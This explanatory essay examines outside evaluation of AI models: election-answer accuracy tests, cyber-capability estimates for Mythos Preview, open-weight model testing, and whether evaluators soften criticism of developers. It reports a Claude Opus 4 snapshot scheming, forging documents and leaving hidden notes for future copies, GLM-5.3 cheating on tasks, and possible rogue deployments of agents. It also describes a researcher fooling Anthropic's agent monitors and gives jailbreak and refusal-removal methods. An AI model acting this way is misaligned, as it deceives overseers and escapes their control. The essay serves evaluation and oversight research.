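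Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had done part of the test through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. A company can add instructions and filters to its website that don't apply to its API. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. That reply is reasonable, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the comparison if it were published. Microsoft said only that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

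NPR also ran its own test, posing as three New York voters with different politics. All five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI replied that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve such answers, and that only about 0.01% of US conversations in a sample week asked who or what to vote for. Outsiders who test a chatbot's answers can't measure how often people ask such questions, because only the company has that information.

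Other groups had already tested chatbots on elections and reported very different error rates. The table includes States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a Forum AI test covered in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study described in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026).

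| Tester | When | Products | Answers that were wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United | January–February 2026 | The same two | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% of answers about elections |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Models from six companies | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
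| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Seven chatbots | 13.9% |

These results don't strictly replicate one another, because the testers asked different questions, tested different versions and marked the answers differently. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states because recent legal changes or disputes made mistakes more likely there. No single number in the table is a good estimate of how often chatbots mislead voters in general.

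Comparisons between companies within one test are more reliable. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 150 questions per model, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini could easily be chance, but its lead over Claude probably isn't. Claude also scored well below ChatGPT in the October test, which used its own questions.

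Two groups separately reached the same ranking, which is better evidence than either result alone. But de la Fuente and colleagues also tested Claude through an API, and they warn that voters may see different answers on a company's website. If safeguards missing from the API made Claude look worse in one test, they could have done so in both.

Outsiders also choose what to study. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask, then put those questions to AI models in both English and Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. This gap could affect millions of people, and a team invited by a developer to look for biological or hacking risks probably would not have checked for it.

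How much a developer can learn from such a test depends on what the tester shares. After the Forum AI study, an Anthropic spokesperson asked to see the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). De la Fuente and colleagues offer researchers their full dataset on request, so others can check their marking.

### Measuring progress across companies

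Some tests of public models measure capabilities rather than look for faults. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results on abilities that could speed up AI research. Much of METR's other work depends on access granted by developers, but this study covered public models, so another group with enough money and skilled staff could run similar tests.

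METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. The new version of the test adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said the field needed much more work.

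These findings describe a trend rather than a defect in one product, so they gave no developer anything specific to fix. They are useful because METR applied one method to models from several companies, whereas each company's system card reports the tests that company chose. But the work is expensive, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all, because of limited capacity.

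### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders sometimes have to judge a model they can't use. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was a large advance in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and in June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence.

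Epoch separated the ability to find a weakness, such as a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, from the ability to exploit it by working out the exact input an attacker would need.

The evidence on exploitation was good. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

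Epoch could also explain why some people had thought the two models were equal. Some scores came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. On other benchmarks, both models were near the maximum score, which hid the difference between them. To correct for impossible tasks, Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score on one benchmark, because its creators had estimated privately that models could fully exploit only 60–70% of its weaknesses. Epoch also checked that its results didn't depend on the exact figure.

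The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious new vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase does not prove that Mythos Preview was far better than older models, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several other AI tools already.

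Giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget could largely settle this, but Epoch couldn't run that experiment without access to Mythos Preview.

Epoch's conclusions also depended on people who had access. Its scores for Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, government testers and companies such as XBOW, a security firm that wouldn't or couldn't confirm further details of its test. UK AISI tested the model directly and concluded that it was a step up from earlier ones. It reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it before. But AISI didn't publish the average progress per attempt, so Epoch had to leave this result out of its index. Epoch also cautioned that the Glasswing partners had received free usage and weren't entirely neutral.

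A reviewer without access can catch misread numbers and weak inferences but probably can't discover a problem that everyone with access has missed or left out. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin said that no good benchmark measures the ability people feared most, finding serious unknown flaws in important software. He was "50/50" on whether the claims were overstated.

### The limits of a customer account

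When researchers test a model after release, people may have already acted on its bad answers. NPR reported the October voting errors the day before the election, when many Americans had already voted. De la Fuente and colleagues collected answers in June and published them in September, which left developers time to respond.

Products can also change during a study. Around 2 February 2026, halfway through the second round of testing by States United, Google's AI search began replacing its written answers about elections with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. All 79 responses the group collected through one test account were links with no explanation. Google's error rate was 0%, partly because there was so little text to check.

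States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. It replied that the change was meant to improve accuracy, reduce made-up claims and make AI search more profitable. A chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions isn't reliable, but an evaluator with outside-the-box access could have asked the people responsible.

Hidden reasoning makes it hard to trace errors to a cause. A tester can record which websites a chatbot cites, but de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between a model's citations and its accuracy. When a model gave a deadline from an earlier election, they couldn't read its raw reasoning to see whether it had found the current one and discarded it. The developer could read that reasoning and then decide whether to fix the search tool or the model.

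Uneven access can also make it hard to compare companies' models. De la Fuente and colleagues questioned five models automatically but typed each prompt into Meta's chatbot by hand, because Meta offered no comparable API. They don't consider Meta's results directly comparable with the others. They also asked each model each question only once per language, although a model may answer differently if asked again.

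A company can also close a tester's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Some companies' terms banned safety testing, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Testers who try to get past a model's safeguards face a much higher risk of suspension than those who ask it how to register to vote, so the public record of outside testing probably underrepresents the most dangerous behaviour. Legal protection could reduce this risk, but it wouldn't give testers deeper access.

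A tester who finds a serious flaw may not know whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI had no settled procedure for reporting flaws like the one for ordinary software. A flaw in a model's API can affect every company that has built a product on it, and publishing the flaw before those companies can respond may put their customers at risk.

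The strongest models may never reach customers. Epoch could draw on results from organisations that had used Mythos Preview, but outsiders had no comparable results for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

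## What open-weight models let anyone test

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version, whereas one with a customer account can lose access or have the product change halfway through her study. With the weights, she can read the model's activations, calculate gradients, fine-tune it as far as her budget allows and publish without showing the developer a draft. The developer never sees what she asked. Other teams can repeat her work on the same file. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication needs lasting access to one version of a model, even after newer versions replace it. For questions about the model itself, her d can be as high as an embedded evaluator's, and no contract lowers her r.

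Downloading a model also lets evaluators keep their test questions private. Anyone who sends questions through a developer's API has to trust the developer not to train on them. In July 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's API, so Z.ai had no way to collect the questions.

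### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several Chinese open-weight models in this way. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards), the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task.

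CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows what an outsider can do without permission. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

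CAISI could have done more with GLM-5.2's weights. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. CAISI warned that anyone running the model could remove the refusals, but it did not test a version without them. Its tests were mostly black-box, even though it had white-box access. Having the weights still helped. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were released. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

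CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but not of the US government, which wants American companies to win. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary responded to the September 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates". This may well affect which questions CAISI asks. It has still published results that favour Chinese models, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Other researchers can download the same models and check CAISI's results.

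An unaffiliated researcher could repeat the GLM-5.2 tests in CAISI's comparison, but not the tests of the American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI measured those models' abilities on versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get.

Competitors can test open models too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. These findings favor their employer, but the GLM results would be hard to fake because anyone with the weights can try the same techniques.

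Epoch AI had no such product to defend. In June it couldn't determine how good Mythos Preview was at hacking because it couldn't run the model, but it could run its own experiment with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

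### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Testing the model as released would have revealed little about this. On one set of biology questions, that version scored zero because it refused to answer.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming the model's general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. The researchers assumed an attacker with real expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

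After this training, the model beat human experts on the questions it had previously refused, but it was still worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored lower than o3, a closed model, on all of OpenAI's biology tests except one, where it led by a point. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below that level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

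Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That error makes gpt-oss seem to add more to existing dangers than it did, so it doesn't help OpenAI's case for release.

OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result, so none of this was independent. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. For its initial review, METR had a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

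METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight. One recommendation led OpenAI to train the model on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes, to improve the skill in which it trailed experts most. METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. OpenAI also had METR delete a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR said its conclusions had not changed.

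Once the weights were public, METR no longer needed permission to test gpt-oss-120b, and its November 2025 progress report lists the model among those it had evaluated. Anyone with enough money can now try to make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI managed to. But a critic who succeeded would struggle to prove that the model had reached "High", because OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would qualify as "High".

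### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by between three and eight months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows each day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

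Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also at Epoch, and from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Who measured it | When | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
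| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. Developers may be training their models towards the public tests, intentionally or not.

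All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public or selected partners could use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the ones companies use internally. If a new kind of misbehaviour first appears in the strongest models, outsiders may have to wait months for an open model capable of it. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), no downloadable model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on the institute's new simulated networks until November.

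### Whether findings carry over to closed models

The case that findings from open-weight models apply to closed ones is strongest for raw ability. Leading models from different companies have broadly similar designs, and their developers train them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues used the same training to stop gpt-oss and the closed o4-mini from refusing requests, and the two scored about the same on biology, even though gpt-oss had been trained on half as much biology text. OpenAI built both models, which makes similar results more likely, and only OpenAI could have run the comparison.

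CAISI's statistics offer some broader evidence that similar tasks are hard for open and closed models. To rank models, CAISI assumes that each model i has a single level of ability θᵢ and each task j a single level of difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is then σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability overtakes difficulty. CAISI has fitted this formula to 35 models and says it predicts results well. It would predict badly if quite different tasks were hard for open and closed models. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. However, an average like this can hide large differences between types of task. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but fell far behind on PortBench.

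The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated to get correct answers and broke instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Anthropic and OpenAI have found similar behavior in their own closed models, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one company's training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, complicates that inference because an open model may have copied a habit from a closed one. Researchers could then expect the habit in both, but they couldn't count the two models as separate cases. A model might also learn to write "this may be a test" from the stronger model's outputs without acquiring whatever internal process produced those words in the stronger model. Abilities may transfer unevenly too. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that tests building attacks, but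 in 41 attempts it never achieved the most serious kind, full control over what the target program runs. The strongest American models achieved it in about 20 of 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

Findings about safeguards are the least likely to apply to other models. They depend on each company's safety training, and closed products often add filters and monitoring that aren't in the weights. Even among Chinese open models, the findings vary widely. GLM-5.2 resisted all of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, whereas DeepSeek's models had been easy to hijack less than a year earlier. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% when asked in English, which isn't evidence about Claude. Tests of the weights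 alone may not describe the developer's own service either, and CAISI warns that Z.ai's API might give different results.

A method is the most useful thing outsiders can take from an open model to a closed one. A classifier trained to spot deception in Kimi's activations won't work on Claude's, because the same position in each model's activations means different things. But the procedure for training the classifier can work on both, and researchers can use an open model to measure how often the resulting classifier raises false alarms. Someone with access to Claude's activations would still have to run the procedure on Claude.

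### What a download leaves out

Open weights come with very little outside-the-box access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2.6 lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". A Swiss public consortium has released a model along with its data and training code, so disclosure is possible, but the developers of the leading open models have mostly chosen secrecy.

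An outsider who finds that GLM-5.3 cheats can't search its training data for the cause, which Anthropic's staff were able to do when Claude answered in the wrong language. She usually can't compare early checkpoints either. She also knows no more about how Z.ai's staff use its models, or what went wrong when they did, than she would about how OpenAI's staff use theirs.

Size is the other obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill five of the H200 chips that CAISI used for GLM-5.2 and part of a sixth, and running the model takes additional memory. Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as running a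 model, though some methods need less because they adjust only a small part of it.

A researcher who only wants to send prompts can rent the model from a hosting company instead. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a similarly capable Claude model. She then has only a customer's access, though not under the developer's own terms. Cost may help explain why so much white-box research uses small models. Che and colleagues fine-tuned one with 8 billion parameters, and the largest comparison of auditing tools used one with 70 billion.

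### Scrutiny and misuse

Anyone who can fine-tune a model to study it can also fine-tune it to do harm. UK AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights irreversible, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Z.ai acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3's weights that it could not control how people would change or use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's Firefox experiment was useful research that a criminal with $1,000 could also have done.

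Releasing a model's weights also makes an evaluator's discoveries less useful. The developer can fix a flaw in a closed model for every customer at once, but with an open model it can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

Defenders of openness point out that open models also help with defence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models' safeguards had blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

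Scrutiny is a stronger reason to publish some models' weights than others. Releasing a model like gpt-oss helped researchers and created little extra risk, because it added little to what attackers could already download. For a model well ahead of every open one at hacking or biology, scrutiny alone seems a poor reason to publish the weights, because the developer can let outsiders run the same white-box tests on its own servers, though they would then need its consent again.

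## Whether evaluators who depend on access publish unflattering findings

Evaluators that depend on developers for access have published criticism of those developers, some of it detailed. But METR has also described publicly how its need for good relations with developers affected what it wrote.

### Criticism that reached the public

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early snapshot of the model, even for use inside the company. Apollo had found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates when this would help it reach a goal. The snapshot forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic said that the snapshot had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that this problem had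 since been largely fixed, but it did not have Apollo repeat the tests on the final model. Anthropic published the system card itself, so it could have left out Apollo's advice.

METR made a more detailed criticism in May 2026. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its own models. In the February report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

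Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR notes in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that someone who chose that answer might have put the chance anywhere from 0% to 50%.

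Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this summary inaccurate. It also worried that staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The survey's wording could also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

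METR also raised an objection that would apply even if Anthropic had run the survey perfectly. AI might do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research, and this could speed up AI progress enormously. Evidence that a model can't automate the whole job therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, months after the release of Opus 4.6, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

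Anthropic had the right to redact or veto METR's review but did neither. METR published two versions. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one omits two complaints about passages that METR expected Anthropic to correct. Readers can compare the two, but they can't see what changed earlier. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. In the first review of this kind, which METR (2025) completed the previous October, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. Without the drafts, readers can't tell whether revisions like these corrected mistakes or softened criticism.

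METR's other reviews of Anthropic followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. It found several supporting claims weak and warned that evaluation awareness might have made the tests less sensitive. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

On 20 October, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. METR said that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in wording and method but changed no conclusions. A week later,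 Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

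### METR's account of its own restraint

The best evidence for the critics' worry comes from a footnote to the same report, where METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note.

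METR said its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. This was one reason it let them leave silently, and it also led METR to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. An evaluator that contests fewer redactions will have fewer arguments with companies but will give its readers less evidence, because a company may see a trade secret in the same fact that an evaluator sees as evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

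METR also left out some unflattering claims because it judged them neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. One commenter on METR's post thought it did this to preserve its relationships. METR didn't give that reason, and an editor with no ties to the companies would probably also cut weak claims of little relevance. But METR disclosed the cuts while describing how its relationships had affected its work, so it evidently didn't consider them entirely routine. The cuts would introduce no bias if METR had removed weak praise just as readily, but METR mentions only unflattering claims in the footnote.

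METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The lack of comparisons may have harmed the public more than the missing claims did. A customer or regulator who learns that agents at four companies might go rogue doesn't know which company to avoid or investigate first.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. There is good reason to believe it, since the main conclusion is not reassuring and an evaluator trying to hide its compromises would not have listed them. Still, METR could believe every conclusion it published while readers got a more favorable picture of particular companies than METR had.

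### What published criticism can rule out

A single critical report disproves the claim that developers suppress all criticism. It is much weaker evidence about partial suppression, because readers see only the combined effect of two unknown numbers. Let t be the share of assessments that would be critical if evaluators were completely free, and s the share of those that evaluators soften until they no longer count as critical. The share of published reports that are critical is then t(1 − s). If that share is 30%, evaluators may have had serious criticisms in 30% of cases and softened none of them, or they may equally have had serious criticisms in 60% of cases and softened half.

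A critical report can also vanish completely, if the developer vetoes it or withdraws. The total number of published reports then falls too, and the critical share becomes t(1 − s) / (1 − ts), where s is now the share of critical reports that vanish. All of the following would look the same to the public:

| Assessments that would be critical if evaluators were free | What happens to them | Published reports that are critical |
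|---|---|---|
| 30% | All appear unchanged | 30% |
| 46% | Half vanish | 30% |
| 60% | Evaluators soften half | 30% |

Medical researchers have measured how often unfavorable results go unpublished or are presented as positive. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and three were published as unfavorable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the agency had judged only 51% of all 74 positive. A drug company could still have cited the three unfavorable publications as proof that it didn't hide bad results.

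Turner and colleagues could do this because the agency had a list of the trials, including the unpublished ones. Nobody has a complete list of AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, but the system cards can't show how many more outside evaluations developers allowed but didn't mention.

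The terms of an assessment affect whether anyone would notice if it were never published. While METR worked on the May review, Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have asked what happened if Anthropic had then vetoed it. By contrast, companies could withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report, so readers know that four companies finished the process but not whether any others started it. A company with unusually bad results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, and its absence would have made the industry look safer than it was.

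The developer's unused veto in October is weak evidence too, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may avoid writing anything the developer would want to veto. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that even AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, can't stop evaluators' hopes of future access from influencing their current work.

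The reviews are also too few to support strong conclusions. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Even if METR published every review it started, five out of five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 45% that any given review goes unpublished.

In its March, May and October 2026 reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or methods but agreed that the risk was low or very low. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low, though we would see the same pattern if developers tolerated criticism of their arguments but not of their conclusions. The absence of a catastrophe since then barely helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model with a 5% chance of causing one would still not cause one 95% of the time.

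METR went a little further in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. By then the terms had changed. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether anything had been redacted and whether it mattered. METR also had much deeper access, so we can't tell whether the new terms made it bolder or the new evidence gave it more to criticise.

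### How much the criticism cost

A developer has more reason to block a finding if it would delay a release, require expensive safeguards or show that a rival's model is safer. Suppose an evaluator has 20 minor findings and five damaging ones, and the developer allows the evaluator to publish all the minor ones but only one of the damaging ones. The public would see 21 of the 25 findings, or 84%, but only a fifth of those that matter most.

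By this standard, the published criticisms did fairly little harm to the companies. Apollo's advice concerned a snapshot that Anthropic never sold, and by publishing it alongside an account of the fix, Anthropic could present itself as open and careful. The May review caused Anthropic some embarrassment and led to a few corrections, but METR also endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to the company. The main conclusion of the Frontier Risk Report did not put any of the four participants at a disadvantage to the others.

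METR also published a more pointed finding, which named one company and described a weakness in a safeguard the company was using. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same trick very hard. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, and the company could use the results to improve its monitors, so it had a reason to welcome them.

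The published criticisms did developers little harm, so we have little evidence of how a developer would react to a damaging one. This doesn't show that developers blocked damaging findings, because there may have been none to publish. A finding can also be important even if the developer welcomes it.

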